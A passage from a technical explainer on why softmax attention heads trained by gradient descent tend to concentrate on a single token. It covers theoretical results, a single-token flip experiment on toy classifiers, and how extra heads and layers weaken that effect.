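The first factor of $\Phi$ is the usefulness gap and the second is a measure of the score gap. The second factor is convenient because $-e^{-s_i}$ changes at a rate proportional to $u_i - \bar u$, without the extra weight $a_i$. When we subtract the same expression for token $j$, the average cancels and only $u_i - u_j$ remains. The second factor therefore grows at a rate proportional to the usefulness gap, and the usefulness gap grows at a rate proportional to the difference between the weights, so $\Phi$ always increases. It starts at zero, because the scores are equal, and is positive from then on. Neither factor can then pass through zero, so the tokens never swap places in usefulness or in score.

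The second theorem gives the limit. The loss goes to zero, the weight of token 0 goes to 1, and all other weights go to 0. Along the way, each of the other weights satisfies

$$\frac{a_j(t)}{a_0(t)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + \frac{\delta}{p}\,\Gamma(t)}, \qquad \Gamma(t) = \int_0^t \gamma\, dt$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest usefulness gap between any two tokens at the start. The integral $\Gamma$ adds up the model's remaining error over the whole of training. To get the bound, Varre and colleagues show that the ratio $q_j = a_j/a_0$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\gamma \delta q_j^2 / p$, and integrate. The ratio then goes to zero provided that $\Gamma$ grows without limit.

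$\bar u$ grows only as fast as the logarithm of $t$. Once the model is mostly right, $\gamma$ is close to $e^{-\bar u}$, so each unit increase in $\bar u$ takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

### How little the limit says about practical training

With ten tokens and an initial gap of 0.1, the bound is $1/(1 + 0.01\,\Gamma)$. If we drop the constants and set $\Gamma = \log t$, then $\Gamma$ is 13.8 at $t = 10^6$ and the bound is 0.88. Every other token could therefore have 88% of the leader's weight, so the theorem guarantees the leader a weight of only 0.11, compared with 0.10 under uniform attention. At a learning rate of 0.001, reaching $t = 10^6$ takes a billion steps of plain gradient descent.

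The constant in front of the logarithm matters somewhat. While attention over ten tokens is even, each unit of $\Gamma$ raises the average usefulness by only a tenth, so the error lasts longer. If the average starts at zero, $\Gamma$ can reach about 115 by the same time. The bound is then 0.47, which guarantees the leader a weight of 0.19, still far from one-hot.

Attention can concentrate much faster than the bound guarantees. In the three-token example at $t = 10{,}000$, the theorem guarantees only that B has less than 22% of A's weight, but B actually has about 1%. Varre and colleagues give a sharper estimate in their appendix, where the losing weights shrink like $1/(\log t)^2$. The example fits this closely: from $t = 1{,}000$ onwards, the total weight on tokens other than A is about $1.5/(\log t)^2$. At that rate, A reaches a weight of 0.99 at about $t = 200{,}000$ and 0.999 only after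 $t = 10^{16}$.

The theorem gives the direction and end point of the drift, but does not determine how concentrated a trained head's attention will be. That depends on the initial gaps, the learning rate and how long the error lasts, and only experiments can measure it for a particular model.

### How the loss changes the outcome

The factor $\gamma$ appears in both equations of motion, so it affects how fast the weights move but not the path they take. If we measure progress by $\Gamma$ instead of time, $\gamma$ drops out. Another loss that leads to the same pair of equations moves the weights along the same path, and the total $\Gamma$ determines how far they go.

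Squared loss is such a case. The loss is half the squared distance between the output and the target vector $\beta_*$, so the output must match $\beta_*$ itself. Varre and colleagues assume that the value vectors start at zero and the scores start unequal, and they arrive at the same two equations with $\gamma = 1 - \bar u$ for a target of length 1. The squared distance to the target shrinks exponentially, at a rate of at least $1/p$, so little error accumulates. Under these assumptions the total $\Gamma$ lies between 1 and $p$, and attention stops polarizing partway.

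To compare the two losses in the three-token example, suppose the value vectors lie entirely along $\beta_*$, with the same usefulness of 1, 0 and −1. Under squared loss, the weights start changing as before, but training ends once the average usefulness reaches 1, because the output then equals the target. The weights are then about 0.55 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.18 for C. Under logistic loss, the weights pass through these same values between times 4 and 5 and keep changing, because increasing $\bar u$ always lowers the loss.

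A regression problem can also be ill-conditioned, which means that errors in some directions affect the loss much less than errors in others. Gradient descent is slow to remove the errors that affect the loss less, and while they remain, they keep pushing the scores apart. Varre and colleagues ran small simulations with condition numbers (the ratio of the strongest effect to the weakest) from 1 to 5, and higher values led to slower training and more concentrated attention. Their published code includes a notebook that runs these simulations. They also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a predicted probability distribution with a target distribution, and saw weaker polarization than in classification.

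### What normalisation contributes

The average $\bar u$ enters the equations because softmax weights must sum to 1. If each weight is instead a sigmoid of its own score, between 0 and 1 and independent of the others, the second equation becomes

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \gamma\, \sigma'(s_i)\, u_i$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. Now a token gains attention whenever its usefulness is positive, whatever the other tokens are doing. In the example, B would no longer lose out to A after the first step. Varre and colleagues found no comparable polarization in their simulations with sigmoid weights, or with ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

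Normalising by a sum brings the average back, even without the exponential. Varre and colleagues prove that the order of the tokens is again preserved for weights of the form $f(s_i)/\sum_k f(s_k)$, where $f$ is an increasing function. How far attention concentrates depends on $f$. In their simulations, $f(x) = x^2$ could lead to one-hot weights, while $f(x) = x$, which permits negative weights, usually did not.

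The paper also compares softmax with no activation, where the scores themselves serve as the weights. The model is then a two-layer linear network, and earlier theory shows that its matrix $V$ approaches rank one, meaning that all its columns become multiples of a single vector. $V$ also approaches rank one with softmax. But softmax drives the weights to a single token, whereas in the linear network they can settle in any direction, for instance spread over all the tokens.

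### Do the values have to train as well?

Varre and colleagues attribute polarization to the joint training of scores and values, not to softmax alone. The weights cannot change unless the scores train, but attention still concentrates when the values are frozen, at least with logistic loss. If the usefulness of A, B and C stays at 1, 0 and −1 while only the scores train, $\bar u$ can never exceed 1, so $\gamma$ never falls below 0.27. The scores therefore keep moving apart, and the weight outside the leader shrinks roughly like $1.9/t$. By $t = 1{,}000$ the leader has about 0.998 of the attention, compared with 0.967 when the values train too.

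Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, had already proved results of this kind for a model closer to a real classifier. Each token has a key and a fixed value, and training adjusts a single query vector $q$, which plays the part of the CLS token's query. One query has to serve all the training inputs. They show that it grows without limit under suitable conditions and that its direction approaches the solution of a geometric problem:

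$$\text{minimise } \lVert q \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad q \cdot (k_{\text{chosen}} - k_{\text{other}}) \ge 1$$

for every input and every other token in it. This is a support vector machine, a classical method that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Here it separates one chosen token in each input from the rest. Once the direction is right, further growth of the query takes attention to one-hot.

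The results hold for any steadily decreasing loss, including the logistic loss, because the margin comes from the exponential in softmax rather than the loss. In general, gradient descent may settle on a token that is more useful than its closest competitors but not the most useful overall, where closeness depends on the keys. Convergence to the best token is guaranteed only in restricted cases, such as a single training input whose other tokens are all equally useful. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) extends this analysis to a wider family of training algorithms and also deals mainly with locally best tokens.

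For joint training, Tarzanagh and colleagues switch from analysing gradient descent to analysing the best solution under a limit on the size of the weights. As this limit is relaxed, attention again selects one token per input, under further conditions on the data. They leave open how gradient descent behaves when it trains both parts together. The theorem of Varre and colleagues answers this question for the much simpler case of free scores and a single input.

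Attention can become one-hot without joint training when the tokens already differ in usefulness, because a head with fixed values concentrates on a token that is better than its competitors. Unlike training with fixed values, joint training also enlarges differences that were tiny or arbitrary at the start, because the chosen token becomes more useful as the head concentrates on it.

Squared loss can also concentrate attention on one token when the values are fixed. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, study a retrieval task with random vectors as tokens. In the simplified version they analyse, the query is a copy of one earlier token, and the correct output is the token that follows it. They fix the values at the correct ones and train only the matrix that combines queries and keys. On typical data, no finite matrix brings the squared loss to zero, because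 a mixture of tokens never equals the one token the model has to copy. They prove that if gradient descent drives the loss towards zero and certain regularity conditions hold, the matrix grows like the logarithm of the number of steps and attention approaches one-hot.

This is consistent with the partial concentration that Varre and colleagues found. In their model, the value vectors can change until the existing mixture matches the target, and training then has no reason to change the scores. In the retrieval task, the value vectors are fixed, so only sharper attention can reduce the error. However, the theorem is conditional, and some of the runs that Gonon and colleagues report are less clear. In those runs, the cosine similarity between the trained matrix and the predicted direction stayed between about 0.8 and 0.95, and they could not tell whether training was slow or was converging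 to a different direction.

### The relative speed of scores and values

Frozen values are the extreme case of values that learn slowly. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, examine the range in between. They train a one-layer model to predict the next token from a sequence that mixes relevant tokens, which occur with only one answer, and common tokens, which occur with all of them. In an idealised version they derive how the two parts of the model grow. The scale of the output part, which includes the values, grows like $\log t$. The scale of the query–key part, which sets the scores, grows like

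$$\frac{\eta_{QK}}{\eta_{OV}}\,(\log t)^2$$

where $\eta_{QK}$ and $\eta_{OV}$ are the learning rates of the two parts. (This holds until the relevant tokens have nearly all the attention.) In their simulations the loss went to zero at every ratio they tried. With a ratio of 100 the relevant tokens ended up with almost all the attention, while with a ratio of 0.01 attention stayed close to even.

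A separate experiment by Vashisht and Ramaswamy suggests why. They fixed the share of attention on the relevant tokens, trained only the output part, and measured how much the loss would fall if that share rose by 0.005. Once the output part had solved the task, more attention on the relevant tokens barely reduced the loss further. In one version of the model, the benefit of more attention faded quickly once the share reached about 0.4, and attention tended to stabilise near that value when they let it train freely. The factor $\gamma$ plays the same role in the value–softmax model, where the scores stop changing once the error is gone.

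They then raised the query–key learning rate by factors of 20 to 100 in models trained on real text. The table gives the share of test cases in which a large part of the attention went to tokens marked as relevant by human annotators or grammar rules.

| Task | Usual rates: strong attention to relevant tokens | Faster query–key learning | Test performance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 12.7% | 43.0% | 56.1, 56.9 |
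| Subject–verb agreement | 41.7% | 76.9% | 92.4, 93.4 |
| Hate speech detection (HateXplain) | 0% | 43.5% | 55.7, 56.9 |

Performance barely changed even though attention changed a great deal, so models that do a task equally well can differ widely in how concentrated their attention is. We would expect this if training has an implicit bias.

The measure, though, is the total weight on all relevant tokens, not the weight on any one of them. In the idealised model, the relevant tokens always receive equal attention because they start with identical values and nothing in the data distinguishes them. If five of them receive all the weight, each has 0.2. Varre and colleagues instead assume that no two tokens start out exactly equal, which allows attention to concentrate on one token. Real training starts from random numbers, so exact ties are unlikely, but small initial gaps may not have time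 to grow.

Training on longer sequences may also contribute. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models trained this way have more concentrated attention, regardless of the length of the text used to measure it.

### From free scores to a real head

The value–softmax model leaves out much of what constrains a real attention head. Its scores are free parameters that don't depend on what the tokens contain, whereas a transformer computes scores from queries and keys, using the same matrices for every input. If training raises the score of "excellent" in one film review, it also raises that score in all the others, including those where a different word was about to get most of the attention. The value–softmax model can't represent such conflicts because it has only one input.

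*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the gradients for a complete attention head, with queries, keys and values, trained to predict one of several classes. For each position, the gradient with respect to a score is again the attention weight multiplied by the difference between the token's own contribution and the weighted average. Value vectors again move most for the positions that attend to them most, and the paper describes the same feedback loop. But many positions may now share one value vector, and if they push it in different directions, their updates partly cancel and the loop weakens. The analysis gives the direction of each training step but does not prove where training ends.

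A second simplification is that the gradient with respect to the output always points along $\beta_*$. This reduces the matrix of values to one usefulness number per token. With several labels and varied inputs, gradients point in many directions. Varre and colleagues call this assumption a key limitation. They also note that polarization continued in their ill-conditioned regression problems, where the alignment breaks down, but these were very small simulations.

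Gradient flow also omits minibatch noise, finite step sizes, and optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's updates. Rescaling could matter because the gradients become very small, which slows the approach to the limit and weakens the push on losing tokens. In a small experiment, Tarzanagh and colleagues divided each gradient by its length so that every step had the same size, and attention concentrated on a single token sooner than with ordinary gradient descent.

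They also trained a vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, for 400 epochs. The CLS token's attention was initially spread across the image patches but gradually concentrated on a few of them, while the weights that set the attention scores in the last layer grew. This agrees with both theories, but it is weak evidence for an implicit bias because a few patches may contain most of the information about the object.

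### When one token really holds the answer

On many tasks, a good model should learn concentrated attention. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) introduces a task in which the answer depends on one token whose position changes from input to input. The model must find that token and compute the answer from it, and the paper proves that a simplified attention layer trained by gradient descent learns to do both.

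Duranthon, Marion et al. (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, work out how concentrated attention should be on such a task. In one version of the task, the relevant token is shifted by $\sqrt{\nu}$ along a hidden direction, and random noise makes the shift hard to see. They prove that softmax attention can reach the lowest error possible for any method, and that it does so when each score equals $\sqrt{\nu}$ times the token's position along the hidden direction. Each attention weight then equals the probability, given the whole input, that its token is the relevant one.

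The best attention is therefore only as concentrated as the evidence justifies. If $\nu$ is large, the relevant token stands out and the best weights are close to one-hot. If $\nu$ is zero, nothing identifies the relevant token and uniform attention is best. Scores above the optimum increase the error because they put too much weight on a token that may be irrelevant. The value–softmax model with logistic loss has no such optimum, because every token can be made to support the correct label and larger scores never increase the loss.

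Selecting tokens also helps when the evidence is faint. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) study classifiers that must detect a weak signal hidden in a few tokens of a long input. As the length $L$ grows, the signal's strength must grow like $\log L$ for an attention classifier, but like $\sqrt{L}$ for linear classifiers, such as one that averages all the tokens. For 10,000 tokens, that is about 9 against 100, ignoring constants. They also prove that two gradient steps are enough to turn the query partly towards the signal.

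An attention head that concentrates on one token is evidence of an implicit bias only if attention spread evenly across tokens would have solved the task equally well. Varre and colleagues therefore tested their prediction on a classifier where each input token reveals the label on its own.

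## The single-token flip experiment

Varre and colleagues built a classification task in which no token matters more than any other. They divide a vocabulary into four equal groups, one for each label, and make each input by choosing a label and drawing tokens at random from its group. The groups do not overlap, so any single token identifies the label and the rest are redundant. A head can solve the task by spreading its attention evenly, by attending to one token, or with any pattern in between.

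### The task and the models

The vocabularies have 41, 81 or 161 tokens, including CLS, leaving 10, 20 or 40 for each label. Each input has ten ordinary tokens followed by CLS. The models have no positional information, so the order of the tokens makes no difference. Tokens can repeat, so an input contains on average about 6.5 distinct ordinary tokens when each label has ten tokens, and about 9 when each label has forty.

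Varre and colleagues trained small transformers, with 128 numbers in each vector, on 10,000 examples and tested them on 1,000 others. Training took ten passes through the data in batches of 256, or about 400 updates. They varied the number of layers (one or two) and heads (one, two or four), tried three learning rates, and used five random seeds. They also trained models with and without the MLP, the small network that works on each position separately after attention, and LayerNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard size.

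The experiment compared softmax with five other ways of turning queries and keys into attention weights. It tested each of the five with and without normalisation, which divides the weights by their total.

| Attention function | Weight before normalisation | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $e^s$ | No |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-s})$, always below 1 | No |
| ELU | $e^s$ for negative scores, $s+1$ for positive ones | No |
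| ELU on queries and keys | Dot product of the query and key after the ELU function has made every entry positive | No |
| MLP | Dot product of the query and key after a small network has transformed them | Yes |
| Linear | The score $s$ itself | Yes |

(For the last two, the weights can add up to nearly zero, so the model divides by the absolute value of the total or by 1, whichever is larger.)

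### Exchanging the top tokens

Varre and colleagues take two evaluation inputs with different labels, run the model on both, and look at one head's attention from the CLS position. In each input, they find the token with the highest attention logit, excluding CLS. They then swap these two tokens and run the model on the altered inputs, each of which now has nine tokens from one label and one from the other.

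A flip counts only if the prediction changes to the label of the inserted token, so a switch to a third label is a failure. The flip rate is the average over both directions and many pairs of inputs. Each head has its own top tokens and so its own flip rate, and the published figure for a model is the highest rate among all its heads and layers.

This invented example uses four-word inputs, two of the labels (fruit and tool), and a model with one layer and one head.

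| Input | Words and their scores | Top word and its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | plum 9, pear 4, fig 3, lime 1 | plum, 0.99 |
| Tool | saw 8, file 6, drill 2, rake 1 | saw, 0.88 |
| Fruit, after the exchange | saw 8, pear 4, fig 3, lime 1 | saw, 0.97 |
| Tool, after the exchange | plum 9, file 6, drill 2, rake 1 | plum, 0.95 |

If all the value vectors are equally strong, the model now classifies the first input as a tool and the second as a fruit. The prediction flips in both directions, so this pair has a flip rate of 100%. If "pear" instead had a score of 8.5, "saw" would get a weight of only 0.38 in the fruit input, and the prediction would stay "fruit". "Plum" would still flip the prediction for the tool input, so the pair's flip rate would be 50%.

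### The result for softmax

Varre and colleagues found that a single token can easily flip the output of softmax models with one layer and one head. The effect gradually disappears as they add heads and layers, which needs a separate explanation. They report the flip rates in plots, without numbers in the text. The appendix has plots for all three vocabulary sizes, with and without the MLP and LayerNorm. It also compares different numbers of heads and layers for the smallest vocabulary, in models without either component. Their code includes the settings and notebooks for rerunning the experiment.

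The finding agrees with the theorem that softmax training drives attention towards one token, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which covers only one input with free scores and guarantees very little after 400 updates. The experiment is therefore the better evidence that a real attention head, trained for a normal length of time, can come to depend on one token even when the task doesn't require it.

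### Why the exchange works

In a one-layer classifier, every vocabulary token has a fixed score at each position, and without positional information that score is the same at every position. The trained head therefore ranks the vocabulary and gives each token a value vector. When attention is close to one-hot, the highest-ranked token in the input decides the label. The MLP and LayerNorm don't change this, because they process each position separately and the tokens still affect the prediction only through the head's output.

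Such a ranking can be almost perfectly accurate while the model hardly uses half its vocabulary. A token from the lower half of a label's ranking decides an input only if all ten of the input's tokens come from the lower half, which happens once in 1,024 inputs. That is about ten training examples and one evaluation example.

After an exchange, the new token decides the label if it outranks the best of the nine tokens that stayed. The procedure makes this more likely because it removes the strongest token on the other side and inserts one that outranked or tied with nine tokens of its own label.

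If we ignore the fixed contributions of CLS and the skip connection, at least one of the two directions always succeeds for a head with exactly one-hot attention. This is because the higher-scoring of the two inputs' top tokens also outranks every token that remains in the other input. Each pair therefore counts as either 50% or 100%, so the flip rate can't fall below 50%. A head with even attention and equally strong value vectors would have a flip rate of zero, because the combined contribution of nine tokens would outweigh that of one.

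We can work out what to expect between 50% and 100% if the scores are random and have nothing to do with the labels. Without repeated tokens, an exchange fails only when the two highest-scoring of the twenty tokens both come from the input that receives the new token. The probability of this is

$$\frac{10}{20} \times \frac{9}{19} \approx 0.24$$

so the expected flip rate is about 76%. Repeated tokens lower it, because the exchange replaces only one copy of the top token and leaves any others in place. With ten tokens per label the expected rate is about 65%, and with forty it is about 73%. A flip rate well short of 100% is therefore compatible with fully one-hot attention. If training happened to give every token of one label a higher score than every token of another, the rate for pairs with those two labels would be exactly 50%.

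### Random replacements and deletions

The choice of tokens makes a large difference. The table compares easier and harder versions of the test under the same assumptions, for a head with one-hot attention and inputs without repeats.

| Token removed | Token inserted | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Top token | Top token of the other input | 76% |
| Random token | Top token of the other input | 53% |
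| Top token | Random token of the other label | 18% |
| Random token | Random token of the other label | 10% |

Whether a flip succeeds depends mostly on the inserted token. A high-scoring token flips the prediction on more than half of the inputs even when it replaces a token chosen at random, while a random one rarely does so even when it replaces the top token. If Varre and colleagues had used random replacements, a fully one-hot head would have kept its prediction nine times out of ten and looked quite robust.

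Theorists often measure the average case. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) describes average sensitivity, the expected change in a model's output when one token changes. It cites earlier work that found transformers learn functions with lower average sensitivity than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. Low average sensitivity is compatible with the easy flips in the exchange test, because a classifier can be unaffected by most changes and still be easy to reverse for someone who knows which change to make.

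Deleting the top token would be an even weaker test than random replacement, because the nine remaining tokens all support the original label. Serrano and Smith (2019) found something similar in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, which studied older text classifiers that used attention on top of recurrent networks. They set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Across four datasets of reviews and questions, it changed in only about 9 to 14% of cases. They suggest this is partly because the evidence is spread over the document, since any of several sentences may be enough to identify a question about sports.

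Serrano and Smith also repeated the deletion with a randomly chosen item from each text, and the prediction changed in about 2 to 5% of cases. The item with the highest weight therefore mattered more than a typical one, even though it seldom decided the outcome. The flip experiment lacks a similar comparison, which would separate the effect of choosing the top token from the effect of inserting any token of another label. For a head with even attention, the two effects should be about the same.

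### Other attention functions

Varre and colleagues plot the other attention functions as the main comparison but discuss only softmax in the text. The formulas still show how easily one token could dominate under each function. Suppose nine tokens have a score of 0, a tenth has a score of 6.8, and the model normalises the weights. Under softmax, the tenth token gets a weight of 0.99. Under the ELU function it gets 0.46, because the weight grows only linearly with the score once the score is positive. Under sigmoid it gets 0.18, because its weight before normalisation can't exceed 1 and each of the others has 0.5.

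For one token to outweigh nine others of equal strength under sigmoid, the nine weights must add up to less than 1. Their scores must therefore be around −2.1 or lower, which means the head gives most of the input tokens weights near zero. Training is unlikely to produce this when every token supports the correct label. Without normalisation, a useful token can gain weight without taking it from another, as the value–softmax simulations also suggest.

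Normalisation hardly affects which label a trained one-layer model predicts, since dividing by a positive total doesn't change which label has the most support. If two sigmoid heads had identical matrices and only one normalised its weights, the same exchanges would flip both, except where the fixed vector from the skip connection or the MLP's nonlinearity changed the result. A difference in flip rate between the normalised and unnormalised versions of a function would therefore come mostly from training, where normalisation makes tokens compete.

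For the linear and MLP functions, the exchange may not be the strongest attack. It picks the token with the largest signed weight, but a token with a weight of −3 can affect the output more than one with a weight of 2. If these heads have low flip rates, part of the reason may be that the test exchanges the wrong tokens.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate on ordinary inputs and still respond very differently to a mixed one. In *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) found a similar pattern in language models with 124 million parameters. They trained versions with different proportions of softmax and sigmoid heads and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On text like the training data, the all-softmax model scored 21.3 and the all-sigmoid model 21.8. The differences were larger on other kinds of text. The all-sigmoid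 model did better on scientific papers from arXiv (77 against 105), and the all-softmax model did better on tweets (134 against 153).

Kang and colleagues did not test single-token replacements, so we can't tell from their results which of these models would be easier to flip. Their results also give a reason not to assume that sigmoid heads always spread their attention. As they replaced more of the softmax heads, the entropy of the sigmoid heads' attention fell, and it fell most when no softmax heads were left. They interpret the mixed models as dividing work between the two types of head, which a classifier with a single sigmoid head cannot do.

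### Influence is more than attention

A high flip rate shows that one token has a lot of influence, but not that its attention weight is close to 1. By the replacement formula, an inserted token with an unusually strong value vector needs less attention to flip the output. Because training strengthens the values of the tokens that receive the most attention, the tokens the exchange selects may have both high scores and strong values. Measuring the inserted token's attention weight along with the flip rate would show how much attention and value strength each contribute.

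A model's design can also affect how far its attention concentrates. Vashisht and Ramaswamy used a similar task, with four classes and ten tokens specific to each, but they added ten uninformative tokens that occur in every class. They trained one-layer models until the loss fell below 0.001. Models with separate value and output matrices, as in a standard transformer, often made confident and correct predictions with little attention on the informative tokens. Merging the two matrices into one greatly increased the attention on those tokens, as did faster query–key learning.

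This total doesn't show whether a single token dominates, but it suggests that flip rates could vary considerably between equally accurate models. Varre and colleagues changed the overall learning rate but not the balance between the two parts of the head. Changing that balance would be a natural next experiment.

### What counts as a mistake

The mixed inputs have no correct label. Each training input contains tokens from only one group, so the training data doesn't determine the right output for nine tokens from one group and one from another. Following the highest-ranked token fits that data as well as following the majority does, though the majority may seem the more natural choice to us. A flip is therefore not an error in the way it would be if changing an irrelevant word made a classifier mislabel a film review. Varre and colleagues describe the test as out-of-distribution, meaning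 that its inputs differ in kind from those used in training.

If the training data included mixed inputs labeled by majority, one-hot attention would produce errors and training would push against it. The experiment doesn't show whether the bias towards one token would survive that pressure. It does show that when the training data don't determine how to label mixed inputs, one of ten tokens decides the output, even though all ten carry the same evidence. This may be enough to support the claim that one token has disproportionate influence.

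The attack also uses the model's attention weights, which an outsider usually can't see, but this is a small advantage in this task. With ten tokens per label, there are 30 tokens from other labels and ten positions, so someone who can see only the predictions could try all 300 replacements. With forty tokens per label, there would be 1,200. This search would flip more inputs than the exchange, which allows only one replacement for each input. Under the earlier assumptions of one-hot attention and random scores, about 91% of inputs with ten tokens per label would have at least one replacement that flips them, compared with the 65% expected to flip from exchanges. The flip rate therefore understates how many inputs an attacker could flip. An exhaustive search would require far more predictions with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a text of several hundred words.

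The most artificial feature of Varre and colleagues' task is that all tokens carry equal evidence. In ordinary text, a few words often matter much more than the others, and a good classifier should follow them. Barnfield and colleagues' task is an extreme case, because the signal occurs only in inputs with a positive label. If a single token carries the signal, moving that token into a negative input makes that input positive and the original input negative. A perfect classifier would change both predictions, giving a flip rate of 100%, which in Varre and colleagues' task would indicate excessive dependence on one token. On real text, a flip rate means little unless we know how much evidence the exchanged words carried.

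## Why extra heads and layers weaken the effect

In the flip experiment, single-token flips gradually vanished as Varre and colleagues added heads and layers. They attribute this to different heads concentrating on different tokens, so that replacing one token changes only one head's contribution. On their account, each head still concentrates on very few tokens rather than spreading its attention more evenly.

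### Heads as votes

Suppose a one-layer classifier has $H$ heads with one-hot attention, and every token in the input supports the same label. Each head contributes equally to the output, +1 for that label or −1 for another, so the average contribution starts at 1. If a replacement switches $c$ of the heads to the other label, the average becomes

$$1 - \frac{2c}{H}$$

When each head attends to a different token and the new token takes over only the head that attended to the old one, $c$ is 1. With one head, the model's output then becomes −1 and the prediction flips. With two heads, the output is 0, and the skip connection or a small difference in strength breaks the tie. With four heads, the output is 0.5, so the prediction stays the same.

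The heads don't have to avoid one another for this to work. If four heads each picked one of ten tokens independently and at random, the chance that at least three picked the same one would be

$$10\left(4 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9 + 0.1^4\right) \approx 0.037$$

In another 46% of inputs, some token would have two heads and none would have more, so a single replacement could at best produce a tie.

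This arithmetic assumes that the heads are equally strong and choose independently, that the input has ten different tokens, and that the new token takes over the old token's heads and no others.

### What the exchange would find

To relax the last assumption, we can give every vocabulary token an independent random score in each head and apply the exchange to the top tokens of one head. The new token has a 76% chance of taking over that head, as in the one-head model. In every other head its score is random, so it has a 10% chance of outranking the nine tokens that stayed.

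| Heads | New label wins | Tie | Flip rate if half the ties flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0% | 76% |
| 2 | 8% | 71% | 43% |
| 4 | 2% | 19% | 12% |

Fully one-hot heads with unrelated rankings would therefore produce the gradual decline that Varre and colleagues report. Their explanation is enough to account for this decline, but a different one also fits.

In the value–softmax model, scores change only while some error remains. Because the heads' outputs are added, the heads share one error, and several heads remove it sooner than one would. In the earlier three-token example, a single head has put 0.92 of its attention on token A by the time the probability of the wrong label falls to 0.011. With four identical heads, each has put just under 0.6 on A when the probability reaches that level, because each needs to supply only a quarter of the total output. Their attention keeps concentrating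 after that, but slowly.

So extra heads may also lower the flip rate by making each head's attention less concentrated. The flip rate alone can't separate the two causes, but measuring the largest attention weight in each head and how often two heads share a top token would. Two heads with unrelated rankings over ten tokens would share a top token 10% of the time.

### When extra heads do not help

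Heads that duplicate each other add no protection. If all four heads rank the vocabulary the same way, any token that takes over one takes over all of them, and the expected flip rate goes back to 76%. Varre and colleagues saw heads become duplicates during training in one version of a separate task on repeating patterns.

A head that supplies more than half of the output determines the label alone. When heads have unequal strengths, the average becomes 1 minus twice the combined share of the heads that switch. If four heads have strengths of 4, 1, 1 and 1, switching the strongest changes the average from 1 to −1/7.

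Experiments that remove heads from trained models suggest that heads often differ greatly in how much they affect the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that Michel and colleagues (2019) could remove 70–90% of BERT's heads with little loss of performance. In a six-layer translation model with 48 heads, only 17 heads made translations substantially worse when removed individually. The number of heads that substantially affect a model's output may therefore be much smaller than its total number of heads.

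However, we can't tell from these results how many heads read separate evidence. In the flip task, four heads that read four different tokens would also look redundant, because any three of them still get every ordinary input right. A head can be removable because it copies another head, does nothing, or reads separate evidence for the same answer, and it protects the prediction only in the last case.

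Even heads that read different tokens can fail together if the new token scores highest in several of them. Suppose four heads read "plum", "pear", "fig" and "lime", and "saw" outranks all four words in three of the heads. Replacing any word in the input with "saw" then switches at least three heads, even if their rankings of the other words are quite different.

### A stronger attack

The exchange uses the scores of one head at a time and isn't designed to find a token like "saw" that takes over several heads at once. Reporting the highest flip rate among the heads helps the attack a little, but part of the decline with more heads may still come from the attack getting weaker relative to the model.

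With the 41-token vocabulary, each input has 300 possible replacements, and testing them all would show whether any takes over most of the four heads. If scores are random, a given replacement has a 0.37% chance of taking over at least three heads. Each input would therefore have, on average, about one replacement that takes over a majority of the heads and about 15 that tie by taking over exactly two.

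The successes would be concentrated in some inputs, because a token that outranks the whole input in three heads works at all ten positions. Roughly a quarter of inputs without repeated tokens would have at least one outright success, compared with 2% of individual exchanges. Ties resolved in the attacker's favor would add more. With one head, the same search would flip about nine inputs in ten, so four independent heads would still weaken the effect, but less than the success rate for individual exchanges suggests.

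Running the search on all 1,000 evaluation inputs takes 300,000 predictions from a very small model, so anyone could check this with the code from Varre and colleagues.

### Whether heads learn to differ

Four heads that all read the same token do as well in training on the flip task as four that read different tokens, so nothing in the task rewards heads for reading different ones. *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game* (Chakrabarti and Balachundar, 2026) makes a similar, more general argument. It treats the heads as players in a game with one shared loss, which does not penalize a head for duplicating another or making the same errors. Training can then settle at a point where no head can lower the loss by changing alone, even though the heads are redundant.

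Their remedy is to add penalties for redundancy during fine-tuning. In a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, this raised hallucination test scores by an average of 8% over ordinary fine-tuning and barely changed knowledge test scores. They didn't test token replacements, so it's unclear whether the penalties would also make a model's output harder to flip.

Two other papers from 2026 analyze when heads start to differ, using versions of the single-location task, where only one token carries a signal. In Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, the signal combines several hidden directions whose strengths vary between inputs, and the model averages the outputs of its heads. In the first phase of training, all the heads move together towards the average signal. They separate in the second phase, after a time that grows logarithmically with the embedding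 dimension, and learn the remaining directions one after another, from the most variable to the least. In a simulation with two heads and 10,000-dimensional tokens, both heads began to learn the constant part of the signal at about time 1 and separated only at about time 10.

*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) examines how much training data attention heads need to specialise. The signal has one constant direction and one that flips its sign at random. Two heads learn the same attention pattern when the ratio of training examples to embedding dimension is below a critical value, and each adapts to one sign when the ratio is above it. With weak regularisation (a weak penalty on large weights), there can be a phase in between where the heads differ only because they have fitted chance patterns in the training data. Different attention patterns are therefore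 not evidence that heads have learned different things. The derivation relies on an unproved symmetry assumption from statistical physics, but simulations agree with its results.

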